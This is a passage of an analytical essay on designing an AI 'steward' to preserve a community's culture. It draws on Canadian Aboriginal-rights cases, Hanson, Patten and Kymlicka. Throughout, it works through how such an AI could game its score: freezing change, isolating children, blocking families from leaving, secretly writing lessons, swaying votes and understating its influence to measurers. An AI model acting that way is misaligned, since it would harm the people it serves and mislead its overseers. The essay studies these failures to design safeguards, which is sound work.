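| Cap of one a year | Freezes at once | Suppresses change in 26% of years | Can replace everything in 200 years |
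| Cap of three a year | Freezes at once | Suppresses change in 2% of years | Can replace everything in 67 years |
| Minimum of one a year | Switches one trivial item back and forth | Adds a trivial change in quiet years | Changes whatever it likes, at any speed |

Tolerance bands lead to freezing, loose caps on change lead to steering, and required minimums lead to cosmetic change. A cap of three with an indifferent steward gives the mildest result in the table. That result depends on the steward having no other aim, which is hard to arrange for a system that also runs a school or a translation service.

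### A fixed baseline in Canadian law

A designer could instead keep the amount of permitted change the same and move the baseline. Canadian judges have argued over a similar choice. Section 35(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982 recognises and affirms the existing rights of Canada's Aboriginal peoples, and courts have to decide which practices those rights cover.

In September 1987 Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō Nation in British Columbia, sold ten salmon for fifty dollars. Other members of her band had caught them under a licence for food fishing, and the regulations prohibited any sale. Elliott's 1997 comment on the case, *Fifty Dollars of Fish*, explains that nobody disputed the Stó:lō's right to fish for food. The question was whether that right extended to selling the catch.

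The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996) answered no, by seven votes to two. Under the majority's test, a court first defines precisely the activity claimed as a right. It then asks whether the activity belongs to a practice that was integral to the group's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans, and whether the modern activity continues that practice. The Stó:lō had exchanged salmon before contact, but only occasionally and as a by-product of fishing for food and ceremony, so the majority concluded that exchange had not been a defining feature of their society. Their later trade with the Hudson's Bay Company didn't support the claim, because the majority considered it a different kind of activity.

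The majority allowed a practice to take a modern form, and a break in its history didn't necessarily disqualify it. But a practice that arose solely in response to European influence could never qualify, however long people had kept it up. The baseline stays at the moment of contact, and everything a community has adopted from its neighbours since then counts as a departure from it.

Critics object that this treats Indigenous cultures as static. Indigenous Foundations' *Van der Peet case* reports their complaint that courts don't apply the same test to anyone else. If they did, only practices from before Europeans reached North America would count as integral to Euro-Canadian culture, which would exclude hockey and Confederation.

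The date also fails for peoples who did not exist at contact, such as the Métis, who are of mixed Indigenous and European descent and formed their own communities afterwards. In *R v Powley* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada therefore moved the date for them to when Europeans took political and legal control of an area. The new baseline is still fixed, and it is later only because there would have been nothing to protect for the Métis at the original date.

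Lower courts have little power to change the test. In *R. c. Montour*, a 2023 case about tobacco imports, the Quebec judge Sophie Bourque set the test aside and recognised a right of the Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke to pursue economic development freely. Fasken's *The Superior Court Proposes To Replace the Van der Peet Test* (2024) notes that Quebec's attorney general appealed a month later. In *R v Logan Kane* (December 2024), Royer, another judge of the same court, held that the 1996 test still bound him until a higher court approved a different one. He acquitted the five Mohawk defendants anyway because he found that the law violated their treaty rights.

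The test withholds constitutional protection from practices that began too late, but it doesn't forbid a community to change, so its effect is closer to South Korea's rule for singers than to a freeze. Van der Peet was still convicted, because without that protection an ordinary fisheries regulation was enough to stop the sale.

### The dissent's moving baseline

Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé would have dropped the date of contact. In her dissent, a practice had to be integral to the culture for a "substantial continuous period of time", which could fall before or after Europeans arrived. Elliott reports that she thought twenty to fifty years would be enough. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Van der Peet Case* attributes the "substantial period" view to both dissenters, but Elliott, who cites the paragraphs, attributes it to her alone.

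The other dissenter, Beverley McLachlin, also rejected the date. Alexi's *The Origin of Aboriginal Rights* reproduces a passage in which she observed that nothing in section 35(1) makes the moment of contact decisive, and asked for continuity with a traditional law or custom. She also described the practice more broadly, as living off the river, so the Stó:lō could go on earning a moderate livelihood from it by modern means, subject to conservation. At that level of description, selling ten salmon to pay for groceries isn't a change. A designer who records "lives from the river" as one item will measure much less drift than one who records each way of doing it.

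L'Heureux-Dubé's rule lets the baseline follow the culture. The steward could similarly compare the community each year with its state 20 years earlier. If left alone, the community would then match its baseline on about 90% of items, even after a thousand years. With a fixed starting point as the baseline, the share of items that had never changed would fall to 61% after a century.

This reduces the pressure to freeze. Saving an item now raises the steward's yearly reward for only 20 years instead of until the end, because after that the new version would have become the reference. Preventing all change gains the steward at most 9.5 points a year, however far ahead it plans. A penalty of six points a year for each suppressed source totals 18 points for all three, which is more than the gain, so the steward suppresses none. With a fixed baseline and a reward every year, the same penalty failed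 to protect the dissenters over long horizons.

The result depends heavily on the length of the window. With 50 years, the other end of L'Heureux-Dubé's range, stopping contact and innovation gains the steward about 17 points, as in the original 50-year example, and incurs a penalty of 12, so a steward with a long enough horizon would close the road.

A moving baseline also puts no limit on total change. Let d be the number of items on which two states differ, and let the rule require

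d(state at year t, state at year t − 20) ≤ 20

for every t. After n windows of 20 years, the community can differ from its starting state by up to 20n items. A steward with another aim can reach that figure by choosing different items each time. It can replace the entire list in ten windows, or 200 years, without once breaking the rule. On a list of unlimited length, the total would go on growing for ever. In effect, the moving baseline is a rate limit of one item a year with some freedom about timing.

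It also protects the steward's own work. Twenty years after the steward introduces the national curriculum, that curriculum is part of the baseline, and members who want the old one back have to use up allowance to restore it. Under L'Heureux-Dubé's version, which protects a practice once it has lasted long enough, a steward that disliked a new custom could interrupt it in year 19, before it qualified. A counterfactual baseline, based on what would have happened without the AI, avoids that problem but turns the steward's forecast into a target.

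### Do cultures now change too fast?

So far we have treated a freeze as a failure. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to think the opposite danger is greater. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects the steering quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Natural selection among cultures keeps them adapted only if there are enough different cultures and enough pressure on the ones that go wrong, given how fast conditions change and cultures drift.

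Three hundred years ago, he argues, the balance was good. The world had hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease soon replaced any that drifted into bad habits. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes. Most of the old cultures have merged into a single global elite culture, and peace and wealth mean that cultures rarely die.

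Hanson's argument covers only norms, status markers and other features that individuals can't easily vary on their own. He thinks technology and business practice still evolve well. His main evidence of maladaptation is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and then stop innovation. Small insular groups that double every twenty years, such as the Amish, would grow 32-fold in a century and eventually dominate.

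If he is right, slowing drift has some value, which strengthens the case for a rate limit. But drift is only one of his variables. A freeze would hold the culture in its present state, which by his account is already maladapted, while conditions kept changing. It would also stop people from correcting the mistake. His standard also differs from a similarity score. He objects to changes that lead away from what works, but a return to higher fertility would lower the score as much as any other reversal of a recorded habit.

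Hanson's argument helps the steward most on variety. He writes that splitting the world into many insular, deeply different groups would help, though he thinks this would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. A thousand communities, each with its own steward, would provide that variety but not selection, because each steward's job is to make sure its community never fails.

Whether drift is now harmful overall is also uncertain. Hanson himself calls the claim plausible "though not obviously" true in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. Low fertility has other possible explanations, and a reader's comment on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that "adaptive" has several meanings, including how well a culture spreads and how many children its members have. A culture can spread well even if its members have few children.

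Hanson doesn't recommend an AI guardian. He hopes that competition among AI systems will produce better-adapted AI cultures, and he worries that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. He would let digital minds change about as much as humans would have changed without them, even if the change happened much faster. He accepts a limit on total change but rejects one on speed, so his argument about drift supports rate limits less than it first seems to.

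### Short horizons and weaker optimisation

Another defence leaves the limits as they are and makes the steward less able to exploit them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses training an AI without updating it on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so that it doesn't learn elaborate long-term plans. In experiments the paper cites, Farquhar and colleagues combined this with approval feedback, where an overseer rates the agent's steps, and avoided reward hacks that take several steps to set up.

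A steward with a one-year horizon wouldn't spend a decade making people easier to manage. It would still freeze the community once the band was full, because one more change would break the limit within that year. It could also still steer the community. If each replaced item cuts school costs within the year, the steward has a reason to make three changes every year for 67 years, without ever planning beyond the current one. An overseer who had to approve each step could stop this, but only if they noticed where three small, reasonable-looking changes a year were leading.

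The designer could also make the steward search less hard for the best action. AI researcher Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The random choice is very likely to be safe, whereas an optimiser with a faulty idea of what makes a good apple might pick the rotten one every time.

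*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula. The threshold is the score that the trusted distribution exceeds with probability at most q. An action above the threshold gets probability P(x)/q, where P(x) is its probability under the trusted distribution, and actions at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to P. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

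Suppose human caretakers spend 95% of years simply teaching. In 4.9% they also discourage outside songs, and in 0.1% they close the road. Suppose too that the similarity score rises in that order. An ordinary optimiser closes the road every time. A quantilizer with q at 10% behaves as follows:

| Plan for the year | Caretakers | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Teach only | 95% | 50% |
| Discourage outside songs | 4.9% | 49% |
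| Close the road | 0.1% | 1% |

This is a large improvement on certain closure, but it isn't safe over time. In fifty years the quantilizer has about a 39% chance of closing the road at least once, compared with about 5% for the caretakers. It also applies mild pressure every second year, while the caretakers do so only now and then. Raising q to 50% cuts the frequency of mild pressure to about one year in ten, but the steward then does little more than imitate the caretakers.

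*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For a culture, it would have to come from somebody's record of looking after one. The caretakers of an isolated village and South Korea's Cultural Properties Committee would supply very different distributions. A quantilizer would amplify whatever its source already did to discourage change.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts good planning as much as bad. Weaker optimisation is meant to help because an agent should have to search harder to find a reward hack than to find the behaviour its designers want. That may be true of a chatbot that has to discover a flaw in its reward model, but the steward's hack is easy to find. Closing a road brings fewer visitors and so fewer borrowed words, and it takes less ingenuity than teaching a child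 to sing.

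## Quebec and the Machiguenga: scoring who raises the next generation

Caps, bands and weaker optimisers all keep the similarity score and restrict what the steward may do to raise it. A designer could instead look for an identity criterion that doesn't depend on resemblance. Political philosophers have been looking for one since the late 1980s, because a government that protects minority cultures also needs to know when a culture has ended.

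Some philosophers think keeping a culture the same is the wrong aim. In 1992 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained that people who try to preserve a culture often pick one favoured picture of it and insist that this version last, whatever happens around it. His later chapter *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* draws on Karl Popper's attack on nostalgia for tribal custom. On this view, people who deal with other societies learn how others live and begin to judge their own customs, so attempts to restore the old unquestioning attitude are futile. But a capable steward might succeed by keeping the next generation from learning how others live.

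The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2009) argues in *Immigration and the significance of culture* that people legitimately preserve a tradition by extending it creatively. This is close to UNESCO's idea of heritage that communities constantly recreate. Scheffler thinks that neither immigrants nor their hosts have a general right to keep a culture as it was, and that immigrants need the ordinary liberties and opportunities. An AI built on this view would protect those freedoms and would not need a survival score. But a designer who does want to reward survival would still have to decide how much change counts as creative extension, because a community that gradually adopted everything from its neighbours could describe each step that way.

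In *Rethinking Culture*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2011) calls this problem the dilemma of essentialism. If we define a culture by fixed traits, the definition is false, because members disagree with one another and share many beliefs with outsiders. Enforcing it would also oppress the members who don't fit. If we drop the traits, we can no longer tell whether a culture has been lost or has only changed.

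Requiring only some of the traits doesn't help much. Suppose a culture has 100 characteristic beliefs and values. If a person must hold 90 of them to count as a member, many lifelong members are excluded, and if 40 are enough, some of the neighbours qualify. Patten doubts that many cultures have a list and a cut-off that would include exactly the right people. A similarity score with a tolerance band has the same structure, except that it compares a community with its own past.

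### Two cases

Will Kymlicka tried to avoid the dilemma by distinguishing a culture's character from its structure. The character is what members believe and do at a given time, and the structure is the cultural community itself, which can persist while its character changes. His example is Quebec's Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, when the Catholic Church lost much of its power over schooling, politics and family life, and a secular provincial government took over many of its functions. Few people would say French-speaking Quebec ceased to exist. A steward scored on similarity to the Quebec of 1950 would have tried to preserve the Church's power.

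Kymlicka says little about how to recognise a cultural structure. Patten notes that Kymlicka calls the task of defining such communities a "vexed problem", yet has no doubt that there are such things.

Patten's second case comes from John Terborgh, a biologist who spent several months of each year in the Peruvian Amazon, near villages of the Machiguenga people. In a 2002 essay in The New York Review of Books, Terborgh described meeting Misael, a hunter who could hit a barely visible spider monkey at the top of the tallest tree. Misael had come from the remote village of Tayakome to Boca Manu, a tiny river port, where he did odd jobs so that his two children could go to a better school than the missionary one at home. He couldn't read, and in the port he was a target for swindlers and bigots.

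Terborgh expected the children to grow up speaking Spanish and the boys to become expert with motorised canoes instead of bows. He thought the family was better off on balance and that the children would hardly notice what they had given up. He still considered the change a loss, and predicted that Machiguenga culture would disappear within another generation or two. Museums would keep the artefacts. A dictionary, recordings and a dissertation on medicinal plants already existed, but he thought none of these things could preserve what it was to think like a Machiguenga.

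In a 2003 letter to The New York Review of Books, Glenn Shepard and Douglas Yu objected that Terborgh treated Machiguenga culture as static, like a species. The Machiguenga had traded with the Incas and helped drive the Spanish out for nearly a century. After rubber traders enslaved them, they survived by isolating themselves until the 1950s. Terborgh had named ayahuasca, a ritual hallucinogen, as part of what made someone Machiguenga, but its recipe reached the area only in the 1950s. A similarity score with a 1940 baseline would have counted the ritual as drift.

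Terborgh replied that those changes had been incremental and that the Machiguenga still lived as hunters and farmers with their own language. He thought the schooling of children like Misael's was breaking the continuity for the first time. Patten agrees that the culture was being lost but rejects the idea that a fundamental change is enough to end a culture, since Quebec's survived one.

### Choice and control

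Kymlicka writes that it is right for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but distinguishes this from cases where outsiders' choices threaten the culture's survival. Patten considers whether this distinction could serve as an identity criterion, though Kymlicka didn't present it as one. Under that criterion, a culture would continue if its members chose the changes and end if outsiders imposed them.

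Quebec passes this test, but so does Misael's family, because Misael chose to move. If enough families did the same, the culture would disappear through its members' own choices. A defender of the test might answer that Misael's choice wasn't free. Terborgh gives this some support in his reply to Shepard and Yu, where he reported that the administrators of Manu Park, where Tayakome lies, had an unwritten policy against firearms, machinery and commerce. He said this left the Machiguenga inside the park in a "living museum" while those outside could buy chainsaws and boats. Patten answers by imagining a fairly prosperous minority whose members move in search of even better opportunities. Their culture could disappear the same way without any hardship.

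Patten proposes that a culture continues to the extent that its existing members control the socialisation of the next generation, or of other newcomers such as immigrants. Socialisation covers everything that forms people's beliefs and values, including family, school, work, media and language. Members control a school, for example, if they make up most of its teachers and decision-makers, or if many of the pupils come from members' families. Losing control reduces continuity whether members give it up or have it taken by force, as happened when states put children in residential schools.

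Under a transmission criterion, a culture's identity depends on who raises and teaches the next generation, not on what that generation believes or does. Quebec passes because French-speaking Quebecers raised the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation raised the next. The case of Misael's children fails because their teachers, classmates and future employers would mostly be outsiders.

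| Criterion | Quebec | Misael's children |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the starting state | Large loss | Large loss |
| Members chose the change | Continues | Continues |
| Members raise the next generation | Continues | Being lost |

Patten's test is for continuation, which is weaker than sameness. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were not the same as each other, so they can't both have been identical to their ancestor. If a community split in two, a steward using this test would not have to count either half as lost.

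Patten built the criterion around these cases, so its success on them is weak evidence for it. It also works well for the Pueblo and, in part, the Irish, who gave up their languages but remained distinct peoples. The Machiguenga case is less settled than the table suggests, because Terborgh's account of Misael rests on two meetings about six weeks apart, and the children might have gone home after a few years of school.

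### Booth's objections

The political theorist William James Booth criticised the account as circular in 2013, and Patten (2013) answered him in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*. Booth thinks we must already know who belongs to the culture to find out whether its members control the children's upbringing, and he suspects that deciding who belongs will bring back a list of essential traits.

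Patten replies that a person can become a member of a culture without already belonging to it. A Somali family that moves to the United States, sends its children to public school, finds work and watches American television is being socialised as American, though nobody thought of the family as American before. People are members because they share an upbringing, whatever they come to believe.

This seems a good answer to the objection that traits are being reintroduced. But a steward would still need to know which teachers count as members, which depends on who raised them, and so on back to some date for which the designer would have to supply a list of members. The transmission criterion therefore also has a baseline, consisting of people instead of practices.

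Booth also asks why continuity would be valuable if it only requires control over how children grow up. An authoritarian elite could have that control, and the culture would still count as continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar worry to Anne Phillips, that the people who control a culture's institutions may not represent its other members.

Patten partly accepts this. Even an illiberal culture includes a language, a cuisine and everyday customs that its members have good reason to value. He thinks a liberal state should try to liberalise such a culture, perhaps by limiting its dominant members' control over children, while protecting the rest of it. He believes people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the things they value, though other liberal principles can limit this, and he rejects a general right to have one's culture preserved.

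His reply works for a government or court that can weigh those other principles, but an optimiser rewarded only for continuity would have no incentive to weigh them.

Booth's last objection is that Patten's criterion seems to imply that French-Canadian culture ended when Britain took political control of New France after the battle of 1759. Today's Québécois then couldn't claim to continue it. Patten answers that government is only one of the influences on a child. The British made no wholehearted attempt to assimilate the French speakers, who largely kept control of their families, language and religion. This is plausible for Quebec, but the answer depends heavily on the weight given to each influence. A designer would have to choose those weights, and Patten's account doesn't provide them.

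### Giving the steward each criterion

Patten and Kymlicka were writing about governments and minorities. The rest of this section is the author's own application of their criteria to an AI, with invented numbers.

Suppose the steward's reward is the share of children's waking hours spent in settings that members control. If children raised by members grow up to reject the ancestral rites, the score stays the same. Silencing dissenters, which could add 4.9 points over fifty years under the similarity score, adds nothing under this one, and neither does stopping people from writing new songs. The steward could let a Quiet Revolution happen, which is a large improvement.

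The steward would still oppose one kind of dissenter, the parent who campaigns for outside teachers, and would still have a reason to restrict outside contact. If children spend 10% of their waking hours with foreign films, visiting traders and cousins from the city, the steward gains ten points by stopping all of it. Adults could bring home a foreign song without lowering the score, because the children would then learn it from members. But a parent who hears about a better school might move there, so the steward would also benefit from controlling what parents hear.

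Patten's account of what makes a culture distinct adds to this pressure. He argues that people share a culture when the same formative conditions have shaped them and not others, much as many biologists define a species by its reproductive isolation rather than its traits. On this account, we would judge how a culture is faring by how isolated its members' socialisation is and how robustly they pass it on. That is harmless as a way of describing cultures, but an optimiser given it as an objective would be directly rewarded for isolating the culture's children.

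Suppose the community has 100 children, a number that would stay constant if nobody left, but 2% of families leave each year. After 20 years, 67 children remain. If the score also counts the children who have left, each departure lowers it, which gives the steward a reason to stop families like Misael's from leaving.

If the score counts only the children who remain in the group, the steward can let families leave, but it can also raise its score by expelling families whose children have many outside influences. Some human groups have rules that would raise such a score, whatever the reasons for them. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism mentions a Pueblo membership rule that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group.

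A designer could follow Patten more closely and require only that some successor group exist. Suppose 40 children are enough to keep a school going, and the steward gets full marks as long as at least 40 remain. The steward could then let families leave freely for about 45 years, after which it would have to stop the rest from leaving. As with the tolerance band, the people who happen to be there when the allowance runs out lose their freedom.

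The steward could also satisfy the criterion while leaving members with little real control. Patten judges control largely by who holds the important positions and who else takes part. The steward could have a member teach every class but write all the lessons itself. If its operator also rewarded it for cheap schooling, it could have those teachers teach the national curriculum in the national language, and the score would stay at 100% because it doesn't measure what children learn. Replacing the whole list took 67 years under a cap of three changes a year, but here the steward could change the curriculum before the next school year.

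One fix is to count the steward's own influence as an outside influence. The steward would then have a reason to stay out of the classroom, which it never has under a similarity score. Someone else would have to measure that influence, though, because the steward would gain by understating it.

Kymlicka's test has a different weakness. Suppose a community goes through ten changes in a decade. Members choose six and outsiders impose four, so the score is 60%. The steward can raise the score by helping members resist the four, as the designer intended, or by persuading them to vote for all four, which brings the score to 100%. An AI that is good at changing what people want could get almost any plan of its own approved this way.

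Outsiders might not need to mislead anyone. Terborgh's preferred solution for Manu Park was a voluntary resettlement programme that would draw the Machiguenga out of the park with schools, health care and jobs. If every family accepted, members would have chosen the whole change, so the culture would have continued by Kymlicka's test, even if the next generation grew up entirely among outsiders.

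### Rights to leave and to have contact with outsiders

A designer could keep the transmission criterion and add two rights that the steward must respect even when doing so lowers its score. One would allow any family to leave. The other would allow members, including children, to meet outsiders and to read and watch what they like. Both should be constraints rather than penalties in the score, because a steward with a long horizon will often accept a fixed penalty for violating a right when the gains from doing so keep growing.

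The right to leave could be almost worthless to people who lack the means to live elsewhere. In the 1970s some Amish communities in the United States asked to take their children out of compulsory schooling at 14 instead of 16. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that children who had to stay in school until 16 were more likely to leave the community, and they won the exemption. A steward could likewise make leaving harder without forbidding it, by keeping the road open but never teaching anyone the national language.

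A usable right to leave therefore has to include some education. Patten borrows from the philosopher Ernest Gellner to list general skills people need for almost any way of life, such as literacy, numeracy and basic work habits. He suggests that the most important may be the language in which a society offers its options. If outside teachers spent ten of each child's roughly 100 waking hours a week on these skills, members would lose control of another 10% of that time.

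The next table shows how much these rights would lower a steward's score if the score also counted the children who have left. This score is the share of children still in the community multiplied by the share of their time that members control.

| What the steward must allow | Score after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Contact | 90% |
| Contact and leaving | 60% |
| Contact, leaving and the education to make leaving possible | 53% |

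The loss could be larger, since better-educated people may leave more often. Members could teach the skills themselves, which would avoid the loss of about seven points from outside teaching, but the steward would then gain if they taught badly.

The right to leave would also change the steward's best way to raise its score. Misael left because the school in Boca Manu was better. A steward that can hold families by force has no reason to improve the village school, but without force, a better school might be the best way to keep them. If it halved departures to 1% a year, the score in the last row would rise from 53% to 65%. The steward might also try to keep families by frightening them with stories about the port. The right to contact helps against this, because parents could ask people who had moved there what it was like.

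Neither right does much for a child whose parents want to stay. The parents decide where the family lives, and in the Amish case they also decided when school ended. By the time the child is old enough to leave without them, the steward and the parents have had about eighteen years to make leaving difficult or unthinkable. The designer could give older children their own right to outside schooling, but that would further reduce the control the score rewards.

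Even with these rights in place, the steward might fail. If 2% of families left each year, only about 36 of the 100 children would remain after fifty years, and eventually there would be too few for a school. The steward would have to let that happen. This fits Patten's view that nobody has a general right to a culture's survival, but a designer who wanted to guarantee survival would have to take away some families' right to leave.
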